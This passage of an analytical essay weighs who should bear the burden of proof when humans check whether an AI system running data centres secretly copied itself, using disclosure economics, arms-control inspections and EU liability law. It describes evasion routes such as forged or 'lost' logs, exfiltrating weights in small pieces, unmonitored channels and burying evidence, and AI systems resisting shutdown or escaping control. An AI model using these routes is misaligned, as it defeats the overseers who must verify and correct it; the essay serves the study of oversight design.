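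| Copies a silent system might have | Average the humans expect | Who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 1.5 | A system with no copies |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | A system with one copy |
| 2 or 3 | 2.5 | A system with two copies |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody |

These are steps in the humans' reasoning, so nobody has to go through them one at a time during an inspection. The humans either see the records or infer that there are three copies, so they learn the truth in every case without searching for it themselves.

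Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who knows how many apples are in a box may describe it vaguely but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist whose customers have never bought from him before and never will again, and even that seller ends up disclosing everything.

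*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold data but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is bad news, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Making the AI system prove its compliance would write this scepticism into the agreement, so the system would know in advance how humans would interpret its silence.

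Writing the rule down may matter. Sobel (1985), in *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes*, studies two parties who each know how strong their own claim is and can pay to prove it to a judge. Their dispute typically has two stable outcomes. In one, either party might win without presenting evidence, while in the other, one of them wins only by proving its claim. A rule about who bears the burden of proof selects between these outcomes. But Sobel's comparison of how well different rules serve society was ambiguous, so his work does not show that the stricter rule is better.

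Milgrom also describes an outcome in which disclosure fails. The buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Milgrom dismisses this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer who receives precise and relevant information ought to use it. But Saddam came to believe that the Security Council would keep the sanctions whatever he disclosed. An AI system that believed the company would treat it the same whatever it disclosed would have no reason to open its records.

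### Whether the evidence exists

Unravelling works only if the evidence exists, the system cannot forge it, and the humans know the system has it. In the apple example, the buyer can open the box and count the apples. Humans have no such direct check for copies of an AI system, because a copy could be on any machine with enough memory. The nearest equivalent is a complete record of everything that left the data centres. If the system could forge that record, it could appear compliant when it was not, and the argument would fail at its first step.

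Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can verify individual facts and, in effect, a statement that the salesman has reported everything he knows. It might be much harder for an AI system to prove that it has reported everything than to prove that a particular log is accurate.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if the company's inspectors can read only a hundred logs and let the AI system choose them, it will choose the hundred that make it look best. The inspectors should then assume that the millions of unread logs are no better than the worst of that hundred. It would be more useful for the inspectors to choose the logs.

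Ronald Dye raised a more serious difficulty in 1985, which is that a party may stay silent because it has no evidence to disclose. In the example with the copies, suppose there is a 20% chance that a storage failure has destroyed the records, whatever the system did. A system with three copies can now stay silent and hope that the humans blame the failure. Half of all silent systems will have lost their records, and the other half will have three copies and be hiding their records. The humans should therefore estimate that a silent system has made 2.25 copies on average. That estimate is too low for a system with three copies and much too high for a clean system that has lost its records.

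If the chance of losing the records rises to 50%, the humans' estimate for a silent system falls to about 1.8 copies, so a system with two copies also does better by staying silent than by disclosing its records. Honest systems that lose their records are punished for bad luck, and humans can't tell them apart from violators that hide theirs. Dye's objection applies to the nine missing days because the storage array could really have failed.

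One reply is that the agreement can require records from the first day, so nobody has to reconstruct events years later, as inspectors in Iraq had to. The company could require the AI system to send a copy of each network record to an independent custodian as soon as it creates the record. If the company's copy and the custodian's copy each had a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the other, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 10,000. The humans could then treat missing records as very strong evidence of a violation, or as a violation in themselves.

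This reply seems convincing for evidence that humans know how to record. It is weaker if one party can make both copies fail, as an AI system might if it managed the custodian's network. A system could also break the agreement through a channel that nobody thought to monitor, and the custodian's files would then show nothing wrong even though they were complete.

Grossman suggests warranties as another option when a quality is too costly to check. A buyer may be unable to inspect how well a car is built but can easily see if it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI system could likewise agree to lose something valuable if a forbidden copy ever turned up. But a warranty is only useful if the buyer can collect on it, and a system that had escaped human control would have little reason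 to give up what it had pledged.

### How small a doubt should be enough

These arguments justify requiring the AI system to produce the evidence and counting its silence against it, but they don't justify ruling against it when it has cooperated and the evidence is still inconclusive. Whether to do so depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly find a breach or to wrongly find compliance.

Let *P* be the chance of a violation, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *D* the cost of a missed violation. For the humans, finding a breach is the cheaper bet when

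*PD* > (1 − *P*)*C*.

Adding *PC* to both sides gives *P*(*C* + *D*) > *C*, so they should act when

*P* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If *D* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. The inspectors' estimate is 20%, so finding a breach would have an expected loss of 0.8*C*, compared with 19.8*C* for finding compliance, which is almost 25 times as much. The system would therefore lose the data centres even though it had probably complied.

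*D* could be very large because some violations may be impossible to undo. If the company wrongly takes back the data centres, it loses their output for a while but can return them if it discovers the mistake. If it misses a violation, the AI system might copy itself to machines that nobody can find or shut down, and humans might be unable to regain control even if they discover this later. The harm would include everything the system then did against their wishes and the lost chance to try a better agreement.

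Suppose a false alarm means the company loses the use of the data centres for a month, and a missed violation means humans lose control of the system for a century. Even if a month without control were no worse than a month without the data centres, *D* would be 1,200 times *C* and the threshold would be about 0.08%. But many violations would not lead to such a loss. If only one in twenty did, and the others did no harm, *D* would be 60 times *C* and the threshold would be about 1.6%. The agreement needs a finite estimate of *D*, because if humans treat a loss of control as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero and no proof could be enough.

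The formula also assumes that a finding of breach prevents the harm, but it may not if the system can resist. If acting on a finding would stop only one in ten violators, and *D* is 99 times *C*, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, because correct findings prevent less harm while false alarms do as much harm as before. A strict threshold is therefore easiest to justify while humans can still take back the data centres.

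### Permission to act in the future

The law professor Louis Kaplow takes a similar approach to licences, injunctions and other decisions about what someone may do next. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), he argues that when an act could do great harm, a regulator should need very little evidence of danger to refuse permission. The driver of a truck carrying hazardous substances should therefore have to meet a stricter standard than an ordinary driver. He compares this with medicine, where a doctor may recommend vitamins with only a small chance of helping, but wants to be almost certain of a diagnosis before using an expensive and risky treatment.

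In Kaplow's analysis, refusing permission for an act loses any benefit the act would have had, and if the act is harmful, refusal also prevents the harm. Let *B* be the benefit of leaving the AI system in charge for another year, and *H* the harm it would do if it were a violator. If the benefit is the same whether or not the system is a violator, *C* equals *B*, *D* equals *H* − *B*, and the threshold *C*/(*C* + *D*) becomes *B*/*H*. Kaplow does not write the threshold this way, but it follows from the costs he describes. A 1% threshold makes sense if the harm would be a hundred times the benefit.

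He also thinks that decisions about future conduct should take account of how common harmful actors are, just as a doctor interpreting a test considers how common the disease is. This partly answers the worry that the inspectors' 20% might rest only on how other AI systems have behaved. Punishing a system for what others did would be unfair, but the company could still reasonably consider their record when deciding whether to renew the system's authority.

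Taking the data centres back would both penalise past conduct and prevent future harm. Kaplow discusses similar cases, such as a court taking away a drunk driver's licence. In these cases, the threshold should also reflect how the rule affects behaviour beforehand. A strict threshold may deter violations, but it may also discourage useful acts that look suspicious. Kaplow mentions doctors who avoid high-risk patients because they fear malpractice claims. An AI system might similarly put off a necessary repair because it would interrupt the logs. The company should count such delays as a drawback of a strict threshold.

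*Law-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, applies the licensing approach to AI. It argues that the law should impose duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders. In high-stakes settings, especially government, it proposes something like requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that the agent follows the law.

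In that proposal the agent has the legal duties, but the person deploying it has the burden of proof. The question is also how the agent is designed to behave, not whether it has kept an agreement with humans. *Acting with AI* suggests that missing logs can shift the burden, but it too is discussing the liability of developers and deployers. Both support the idea that those who control an AI system or its records should have to answer for gaps in the evidence, but neither proposes making the AI system itself prove that it complied.

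### What an honest system could gain

Having to prove its compliance could also help an honest AI system. Hans Blix made a similar argument about states in his *Introductory lecture* (2002) to trainee inspectors in Geneva, saying that a state should see inspection "as an opportunity rather than as a burden". A state with no banned weapons cannot easily convince its neighbours just by saying so, but if it cooperates with thorough, independent inspectors, it can benefit from their credibility. Blix gave South Africa as his example.

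The same could be true of an AI system that has kept its agreement. If it cannot prove this, it may face the same restrictions as a system that would break the agreement at the first opportunity. Proving its compliance might persuade the company to let it run more buildings or do repairs without prior approval. An honest system might therefore prefer a demanding inspection to an easy one, because a violator could pass the easy one too. Blix told the trainees that after inspectors failed to detect Iraq's violations before 1991, people generally agreed that "cosmetic inspection is worse than none", since it could give other states unjustified confidence.

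Blix was speaking about states, and his argument depends on inspectors who can recognise good evidence and governments that will act on the inspectors' reports. For the data centres, the company would have to tell the AI system beforehand which records would be enough and what it would get for providing them. Without those terms, an honest system would bear the burden of an inspection with no good reason to expect the benefits.

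## The case for making humans prove a violation

The 1% threshold for the data centres was based on the assumption that a false alarm would do little harm, because the company could return the buildings if it discovered its mistake. But an AI system more capable than the company's staff might refuse to hand the buildings over. If it fought to keep them, a false alarm could do as much harm as the violation the humans feared.

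That danger is one reason to put the burden of proof on the humans instead. The other reasons concern how a verifier may behave when it has nothing to prove, what an honest prover has to reveal, and what terms both parties could reasonably accept.

### When a false alarm starts a fight

The threshold *C*/(*C* + *D*) was 1% because *D*, the loss from a missed violation, was 99 times *C*, the loss from a false alarm. If the two losses are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. With the inspectors' estimate of a 20% chance of a violation, finding a violation would then have an expected loss of 0.8*D*, compared with 0.2*D* for finding compliance, so the company should leave the system in charge.

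Setting *C* equal to *D* assumes that every false alarm ends in disaster. Suppose instead that a false alarm always does one unit of harm in lost output and a missed violation does 99. If a wrongly accused system fights back, the false alarm does another 99 units of harm.

| Chance that a wrongly accused system fights | Average cost of a false alarm | Threshold for finding a breach |
|---|---|---|
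| 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10% |
| 25% | 25.75 | 21% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 34% |
| 100% | 100 | 50% |

The inspectors' 20% stops being enough once the chance of a fight reaches about one in four.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has a strong incentive to resist shutdown or retraining, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. It has that incentive even if it has kept its agreement. They also expect conflicts over shutdown or retraining to escalate. An AI that harmed one executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from many more people, so it would have reason to disable all of them permanently.

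The argument is much weaker when the response is mild. A system that loses its outside connections for a week has less reason to fight than one that loses its data centres permanently. Requiring more evidence against a system that is likely to fight also has perverse effects. Every system gains by seeming willing to fight, and one that would hand over the data centres peacefully gets the least protection from a false alarm.

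### Demands without an end

A verifier that never has to prove a violation can respond to each piece of evidence by asking for more. The company's inspectors ask for the network logs, then the repair records, then an explanation of the electricity use in March. Each request may be reasonable, but because the inspectors never have to say which violation they suspect, they never have to accept that the system has provided enough evidence.

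This produces false alarms even if the inspectors are honest. Suppose a compliant system has a 2% chance of failing to meet any given request, perhaps because of a disk fault, and a single failure counts as a breach. If the failures are independent, the system has an 18% chance of failing at least one of ten requests and a 64% chance of failing at least one of fifty, and it will eventually fail one if the requests never stop.

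If a list is fixed in advance, the system can preserve the records it will need, and the inspectors have to decide what would satisfy them before they see the results. Hans Blix wanted to give Iraq such a list in February 2003, but the Security Council never adopted his plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. The later American proposal allowed intrusive inspections of only one production facility. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations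 under it, but the Americans judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

A violator can also learn from a fixed list what nobody will check. The agreement could partly avoid this by fixing the number and type of inspections but not their exact targets. For example, it might let the company choose any hundred logs and visit any two buildings each year without notice. The system would know when the inspection was over but wouldn't know in advance which records it would cover.

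An agreement could include such a list and still put the burden of proof on the AI system, so the problem of endless demands is mainly a reason to state the terms clearly. Putting the burden on the humans protects the system further, because they must eventually name a violation. With only a list, the system has to trust them not to add to it.

### What an honest prover has to reveal

Even a short list may ask for something dangerous. Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to check. To deter cheating, monitoring has to detect it often enough. Ignoring the discount for future payoffs, their condition is

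[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the rival can withdraw if it discovers cheating. *G* is what the cheater gains from new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side includes *λ* because, in the model, everyone immediately learns of a successful attempt. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, *τ* must be at least 44%.

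But monitoring can also reveal where a state is weak. If the rival would learn enough to gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, the state cannot safely admit the monitors. Suppose the state reaches that point when monitors have a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and the rival needs a higher chance than that to accept the deal. Then no amount of monitoring works for both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

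They argue that it explains much of Iraq's obstruction. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. In the captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, yet senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

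The argument that a verifier can treat silence as proof of guilt is weaker when disclosure is dangerous, because an honest prover then also has a reason to refuse. A seller with a full box of apples loses nothing by opening it, but Saddam could have lost his government or his life by disclosing.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and avoided the war. That seems too confident, because Saddam also believed that the sanctions would continue whatever he revealed, and President Bush may have wanted him gone anyway. A simpler example is Britain between the world wars, which opposed inspections of its forces because, as the Admiralty put it, some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". An ally or an enemy checking Britain's compliance could have discovered the weakness it was hiding.

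Coe and Vaynman write only about states, but an AI system could have similar secrets. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which largely determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware could run the system, retrain it to pursue other goals, or privately test millions of inputs to find some that make it fail. Its stored notes and records of past work could show where its backups are and which people it relies on. Its plans could reveal how it would respond to an attempted shutdown, which would let someone block each step beforehand. Even if the company didn't exploit any of this, an inspector could sell the weights to a competitor, or a hacker could steal them from the inspector.

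How much the system would lose depends on what the verifier already has. A developer normally holds the weights of its own model, so showing them to the developer adds little exposure. Humans may also have good reason to want this exposure, since they are safer if they can disable the system. Salib and Goldstein favour some legal rights for AI systems but oppose comprehensive privacy rights, because an AI could use privacy to develop dangerous capabilities unseen. They add that two sides are more likely to fight if they cannot judge each other's strength. The trade-off gives humans a reason to limit what inspectors learn and pass on, but it hardly justifies letting a powerful AI system keep inspectors out.

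Such limits can work. For the INF Treaty, the United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there. A device on the data centres' outgoing connections could similarly report whether enough data had left to contain the system's weights, without showing what the data was. The device would need to keep a running total, because otherwise the system could send the weights in small pieces over several months. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether the prover complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party, which can be difficult, as the CIA's use of the UN inspections shows.

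### Fairness and the proposal for AI rights

The humans also make promises under the data-centre agreement. They might promise to give the system computing time in return, or to leave it in charge for a year. If the system has to prove both its own compliance and any violation by the humans, it loses every dispute that the evidence doesn't settle. The system might refuse those terms, or agree to them without intending to comply.

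That argument supports reciprocity, but it does not show that the accuser should bear the burden of proof. The agreement would be just as reciprocal if each party had to prove its own compliance. The comparison with criminal trials is also limited, because the presumption of innocence partly protects people from a state much stronger than they are, whereas the AI system may be stronger than its accusers. A wrongful conviction also harms a person, and it is unclear whether anything can harm an AI system in the same sense.

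Salib and Goldstein avoid that last question by arguing from human safety. They propose that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring basic tort suits, which seek compensation for wrongs such as the destruction of property. Corporations already have these rights, although nobody thinks they are conscious.

The argument starts with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

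| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. They would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking does not help, because it already expects the humans to disable it.

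A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI would obey only if it got more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this to ignoring the AI only if they kept more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, so 5,000 is enough to divide, but if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, there isn't enough for both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

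Contracts let humans and AIs both gain from trade. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, so a side that expects trading to last that long should keep the peace if it expects the other side to do the same. Courts make these trades possible because a party that doesn't get what it was promised can sue.

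Salib and Goldstein describe suits for breach before a neutral court and note that enforcing contracts requires due process, but neither point settles who should have to prove that an AI broke an agreement. If AI systems used ordinary courts, the party that sued would normally have the burden of proof, so a company suing over the data centres would have to show a violation. This follows from ordinary court procedure, so Salib and Goldstein should not be cited as supporters of the rule.

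Their payoffs can still show how false alarms might undermine cooperation. Suppose each trade carries a small chance that humans wrongly find a breach and shut the AI down. If that chance is more than about 0.06%, the AI would expect to earn less than 5,000 from trading and would do better to attack at the start. The payoffs are illustrative, so 0.06% is not a real-world estimate. But peaceful trade is worth less to an AI that expects humans to punish it by mistake. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about arms control, where a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely.

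The proposal helps less with the promises that matter most in the data centres. Salib and Goldstein say that a contract not to attack one another would be unenforceable, since a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case and nobody to bring it. A secret copy that let the system escape human control would raise the same problem. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to improve themselves or to replicate without oversight, which are close to the two things the data-centre agreement forbids.

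### If humans never find the violation

The main objection to making humans prove a violation is that an AI system more capable than they are may leave no evidence of one. If humans can never prove a violation, the system can copy itself without being punished, and the rule protects violators as well as honest systems.

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for a single trade show how much honesty depends on detection. A seller who delivers gets 3. One who takes the money and delivers nothing gets 5 if nobody enforces the contract and 2 if a court does. If courts enforce it with probability *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, so delivering is the better choice only if *d* is above two-thirds. That seems achievable for a vaccine, because the buyer knows whether it arrived, but the company may have no idea that a copy of the AI system exists. In this respect, a copied AI system resembles a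 cyber weapon, which Coe and Vaynman describe as much harder to monitor from outside than a large, distinctive warship.

One reply is that making the AI system prove its compliance may deter violations poorly, because it punishes honest systems too. Suppose that under this rule inspectors find 95% of violators and 80% of compliant systems in breach, since hardly any system can prove its compliance. Complying lowers the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points. If the humans have the burden instead, they might catch 40% of violators and wrongly accuse 1% of compliant systems, so complying lowers the chance by 39 points. This fits Sanchirico's finding that a party's conduct responds most when the other side has the burden. But if the humans catch only 5% of violators, the difference is 4 points, and putting the burden on the AI system deters better. The reply therefore works only if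 humans can catch a fair share of violators, and the objection is that they can't.

If the agreement counted any gap in the records as a breach, the humans could prove a breach by pointing to the nine missing days. But this rule would not catch a system that forges its records, and it would put part of the burden back on the AI system, which would be held responsible for a storage failure.

Lowering the standard of proof is an even larger concession. If the humans have the burden but only need to show a 20% chance of a violation, that is nearly the same as requiring the AI system to show an 80% chance that it complied. The presumption of compliance would still exist in name, but the system would lose most of the protection it provides.

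A more convincing reply is to apply the rule only to violations that humans can detect themselves. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily spot one in a shipyard. The same governments did not agree to limit military aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. Training a successor as capable as the AI system would probably use many chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Humans could measure that use with meters the system does not control, so they could reasonably accept the burden of proving this violation. But copying the system might take only one transfer, and the copy could then sit unused on a distant disk. Humans may not be able to prove that the copy exists until it starts to act, when they may no longer be able to stop it.

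## Two other views: divide the burden, or do not rely on agreements

Neither rule works well for deciding whether a hidden copy of the AI system exists. The company cannot prove that there is one, and an honest system cannot prove that there is none, so whichever party has the burden of proof will lose on that point, even if it is right.

One view is that the two sides should divide the burden of proof. The AI system has to produce the evidence, and the humans have to justify any severe response. A more pessimistic view is that no rule of proof can make an agreement with a far more capable mind reliable, so humans should agree with one another not to build such a mind.

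### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a suspected state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Article IX sets out what happens when one member suspects another of breaking the treaty.

The accuser can start by asking for an explanation. The accused state has ten days to provide information that resolves the doubt and explain how it does so. If the reply is inadequate, the accuser can ask the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to obtain a better one, and the Council can call for a group of experts to examine the data.

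The accuser can also request a "challenge inspection" of any place under the other state's control, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The Council can stop the inspection within twelve hours, but only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state can vote on this. The accused state may get only twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

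During the inspection, that state has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may protect sensitive sites and data unrelated to the treaty. If it offers less than full access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts.

The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated, and the Council decides whether the state broke the treaty. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost. If the Council wants further action, it can make recommendations to the conference of all members, which can consider sanctions.

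Article IX puts the burden of producing evidence on the accused state. It does not specify who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, or how sure the Council must be. But it requires the state to make an effort, which is fairer than what Iraq faced. A state that opened every building and answered every question would have done its duty even if nobody could account for some old nerve agent, whereas Iraq could have cooperated just as fully in 2003 and still failed.

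The procedure is useful only if the accusers choose it over force. In April 2018 a US-led coalition launched air strikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. No state had requested one in the two decades since the treaty took effect, so there was little evidence of how well it would work.

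In the data-centre agreement, the company could ask about the nine missing days and expect an answer within ten days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the company could send inspectors, and the AI system could offer them readings from a sealed network meter instead of its weights. A panel independent of the company would judge the result. The comparison with the Executive Council, where states judge another state, is imperfect because the panel's members would be humans judging an AI system, and the system might expect them to side with the company.

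### How EU law treats a manufacturer that withholds evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers people harmed by defective products, including software and AI systems. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because manufacturers usually know much more about their products than claimants do, the directive also gives claimants a right to evidence and some presumptions in their favour.

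A claimant who has enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from information it already holds. The court can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

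If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. A product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions by proving that the product was not defective.

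Another presumption can apply even if the manufacturer discloses its evidence. It covers cases so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving them, for example by having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court presumes the rest, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

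The European Union describes this lower standard in the directive's preamble as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". But the law firm Bird & Bird, in *Has the Revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof*, writes that the presumption for withheld evidence "seems to establish a sort of reversal". Both descriptions are partly right. The claimant has the burden at the start, but once a presumption applies, the manufacturer loses if the evidence about the defect is inconclusive. A manufacturer can avoid the presumption for withheld evidence by disclosing the evidence it has.

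The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date the EU clarified with a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and many were late. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished and another twelve had started. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Italy has a separate decree for people harmed by AI systems, in force since 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes it as combining disclosure with a rebuttable presumption of causation.

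The directive would not settle a dispute over the data centres. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and they claim from a business such as the AI's developer, never from the AI system. If a court wrongly presumes a defect, the manufacturer loses money, which is much easier to put right than a fight with a powerful AI system.

### A ladder of responses for the data centres

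Neither text concerns an agreement with an AI system, but the data-centre agreement could borrow from both.

| What the inspectors face | What they may conclude | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system refuses access and offers no workable alternative | The withheld evidence is probably unfavourable | Presume a violation until the system rebuts it, and restrict the system meanwhile |
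| The system cooperates but cannot explain a gap | Nothing yet | Impose limited restrictions that it can reverse |
| They find a forbidden copy, a successor, or reliable records of either | The system broke the agreement | Take back the data centres for good |

Lawyers call the conclusion in the first row an **adverse inference**, meaning that the judge concludes the withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. But an honest party may also withhold evidence because disclosing it is dangerous, as Iraq's concern for Saddam's security showed. The system should therefore have a chance to propose another way to establish the facts, as a state does under Article IX. If the system proposes nothing workable, the company can draw the inference, but it should not take the data centres permanently, because it still hasn't identified a copy or successor.

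The nine missing days belong in the second row, so the company could cut the outside connections for a week without concluding that the system did anything wrong.

Comparing the harm from false alarms and missed violations supports treating these responses differently. Suppose, as before, that a missed violation does 99 units of harm, and that a wrongly accused system has a 50% chance of fighting if the company tries to take the data centres permanently. The company should then take them only if the chance of a violation is above 34%. A week's disconnection might do a quarter of a unit of harm through lost output and carry a 2% chance of a fight, so a false alarm would do 2.23 units of harm on average. Even if disconnection prevented only half the harm of a real violation, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a violation were above about 4%. The inspectors' 20% therefore justifies the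 disconnection but not the permanent loss.

Being able to disconnect the data centres also raises the threshold for taking them, because the company no longer has to choose between taking them and doing nothing. Compared with disconnecting them, taking them prevents another 49.5 units of harm if there was a violation and causes another 48.27 if there wasn't. Taking them is therefore the better choice only if the probability of a violation is above about 49%. The milder option helps less if disconnection does little good, as it would if a copy had already escaped.

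A reversible restriction can still become permanent in practice. If the system must explain the nine days before its connections are restored, and the records no longer exist, the connections will stay off indefinitely. This is how sanctions on Iraq lasted twelve years. It would be better to end the restriction once the system has done something it can do, such as replace the storage array and send copies of future records to an independent custodian. To extend the restriction, the company would have to bring new evidence to the panel.

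The ladder also gives a violator a reason to claim that it lost its records, because the company responds more mildly to a gap than to a refusal. The agreement could reduce this temptation by treating missing records as a refusal if the system had a duty to keep a second copy and did not. The EU treats missing logs similarly. This rule would be harsh on a system that lost both copies by accident, but such accidents should be rare.

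### A violator that hands over everything

The ladder's main weakness is that a violator can give the inspectors everything they ask for and hide the rest. It could open every building, supply every log and plausibly explain the nine days while a copy that left through an unmonitored connection sits on someone else's machine. The inspectors would not have found the copy, and they would have no refusal or gap to respond to.

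The ladder would therefore penalize clumsy or defiant systems most harshly, including innocent ones. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and would have faced adverse inferences even after it had destroyed its weapons, while a country that was still armed but better at deceiving inspectors might have faced none.

A violator could also hide the important evidence among masses of other material. The law firm CMS expects the EU presumption to put pressure on manufacturers, who may be tempted to disclose too much. It also points out that manufacturers will have to prepare understandable summaries, a job that independent experts have mostly done until now. That change would be risky in the data centres, because inspectors who cannot read millions of logs might trust a summary written by the AI system they are supposed to check.

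The EU presumption for complex cases helps somewhat, because the company could show that a violation was likely without explaining how the system did it. For example, it might find an unexplained rise in electricity use while the logs showed no large jobs. But it would still need some evidence, and a 20% suspicion does not make a violation likely.

A stronger defence is to limit what every system can do, whether or not anyone suspects it. The company could meter and strictly limit all outgoing data from the first day, so that even a perfectly cooperative violator could not send out its weights. Honest systems would face the same limit, and someone would have to know about every connection. Dividing the burden adds little protection against violations that humans can neither block nor detect.

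### Why humans might be unable to take part in such deals

Some people think this problem can't be solved when the AI system is far more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on the book's website, argues against the hope that AI systems would need laws and property rights to deal with one another, and that the same laws would keep humans safe.

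The essay questions whether several competing AI systems would exist. One might dominate the rest, or several might merge or build a single successor to represent their combined goals. The essay treats this question as hard to judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AI systems exist.

Those systems might be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves so that other AI systems could see that they were trustworthy. Or two of them could oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them. These methods could let them make agreements without guessing whether the other side would keep them.

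According to the essay, humans could not do the same. They would probably lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design for a mind, or to tell a design that would cheat them from one that would not. The essay allows that some minds may be able to spot every swindler without being the most capable, but considers it extremely unlikely that humans are among them.

Suppose the AI system in the data centres offered to build an auditor, a second AI that would watch it and report any violation. The company's engineers would have to decide whether the auditor was honest. If they couldn't tell a dishonest auditor from an honest one, their estimate of the probability of a violation should stay at 20%. If the system could offer only evidence that a violator could produce equally well, the choice of rule would decide the outcome whatever the system did, and the system would have no reason to comply.

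The essay also argues that humans would lack the power to enforce their rights. An AI system could take human property without losing the trust of other AI systems, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. The essay compares laws that put humans in charge of much more capable AI systems to a city's laws that put mice in charge of people. It argues that we can expect such an arrangement to collapse even if we don't know when.

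The claim about power is separate from the claim about checking, because humans might detect every violation and still be unable to do anything about it. Salib and Goldstein, who hope that trade will prevent conflict between humans and AI systems, partly accept this. One of them told a reader of their paper that there are "no guarantees", because the two sides might one day have nothing to gain from trade.

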